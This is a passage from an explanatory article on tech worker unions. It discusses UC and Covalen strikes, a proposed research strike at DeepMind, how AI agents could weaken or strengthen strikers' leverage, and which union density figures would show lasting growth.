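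The University of California's tech workers had an advantage over the Times staff because their union, UPTE, also represents healthcare and research workers, whose absence immediately affects a hospital. Programmers benefited from pressure that they could not easily have applied alone. A photograph published with Petcoff's interview shows UPTE members telephoning colleagues in February 2025 to prepare for a strike authorisation vote. Short strikes followed that spring, and the union settled its contract late in the year.

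Workers at Covalen, Meta's Irish contractor, went on strike twice in 2026 without winning collective bargaining. These few cases don't support a simple rule about whether tech strikes work. The union that achieved the most had members in jobs where a stoppage has immediate effects, and the employer already recognised it.

### How a research strike would work

DeepMind's organisers have discussed research strikes, in which staff would keep Gemini running but stop improving it. For example, a researcher might maintain the current model and answer colleagues' questions but stop testing a new training method.

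This would answer Tan's objection that a strike by development staff does little harm because their work only brings benefits later. Much of an AI laboratory's value depends on having the next model ready before its rivals do. Google could lose customers and prestige if a model were delayed by two or three months, even if Gemini earned as much as usual in the meantime. The action would also avoid cutting off hospitals, schools and other users who have no part in the dispute.

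But a research strike would be hard to organise. Experiments often fail, so managers and fellow strikers would find it hard to tell whether someone was holding back or their experiments had failed. Supporters might lose confidence if they could not see anyone else taking part. Google could also move urgent projects to its researchers in California. Because the effect would take months to appear, the strikers would need to stay united for much longer than the Times staff did. Liguori told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close.

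### Strikes when AI agents do the work

AI agents make it easier for a company to keep operating during a strike. A manager who could never have covered for ten programmers might be able to direct agents that fix bugs and release small updates. The Times kept its site running through a strike in 2024, when such agents were much less capable. A company facing a strike now could probably also continue some development work.

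Outside tech, employers have already considered using AI to do strikers' work. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a paper on how digital technology helps employers resist unions, cites a dispute at Boston University, which denied that it would replace striking teaching assistants with AI. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that a company whose monitoring software recorded every keystroke could also search for anyone who had typed "union".

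Agents could also give some workers more power. If five engineers supervise the agents that do the work of fifty, a strike by those five may stop as much work as a strike by fifty did before. The few people who understand a company's systems well enough to catch an agent's mistakes would be especially hard to replace. The company could let the agents run without review, but that would put its products and its customers' data at risk.

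Which effect is larger depends on how much human checking the agents need. While companies need skilled reviewers, a small group of them could have considerable power, but colleagues replaced by AI would have none. If agents become reliable enough to check one another, the reviewers will lose that power too. DeepMind's organisers seem to have this in mind when they urge colleagues to unionise soon. No strike has tested how long a software company can operate with agents alone.

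### What would show a lasting rise

The first US union density figures to cover the 2026 campaigns should appear in early 2027, and the next set a year later. If computing employment stays at about 6.5 million, unions would need roughly 261,000 members to reach 4.0% density, or 22,000 more than in 2025. Holding that level for a second year would be good evidence of a lasting rise, provided membership also grew, because density can also rise when companies lay off non-union workers.

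If the figures for both 2026 and 2027 stay at 3.7% or 3.8%, and membership does not rise above the 2023 total of 242,000, the new campaigns will not have changed the size of the movement. They might still have improved conditions at particular companies.

In Britain, the figures to watch are union density in the information and communication sector, which the government publishes each spring, and any membership counts that UTAW and Prospect release. The number of tech employers that recognise a union would be more informative than the number that allow one to recruit. A recognised bargaining unit at DeepMind would cover only about 1,000 people, too few to noticeably change national survey figures, but it would show that a union can win recognition at a leading AI laboratory.

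Contracts will take longer to judge. The University of California's agreement runs until 2028, when the union will have to defend its layoff protections in new talks. By then the university will have a much better idea of how many of its programmers' tasks AI can do.
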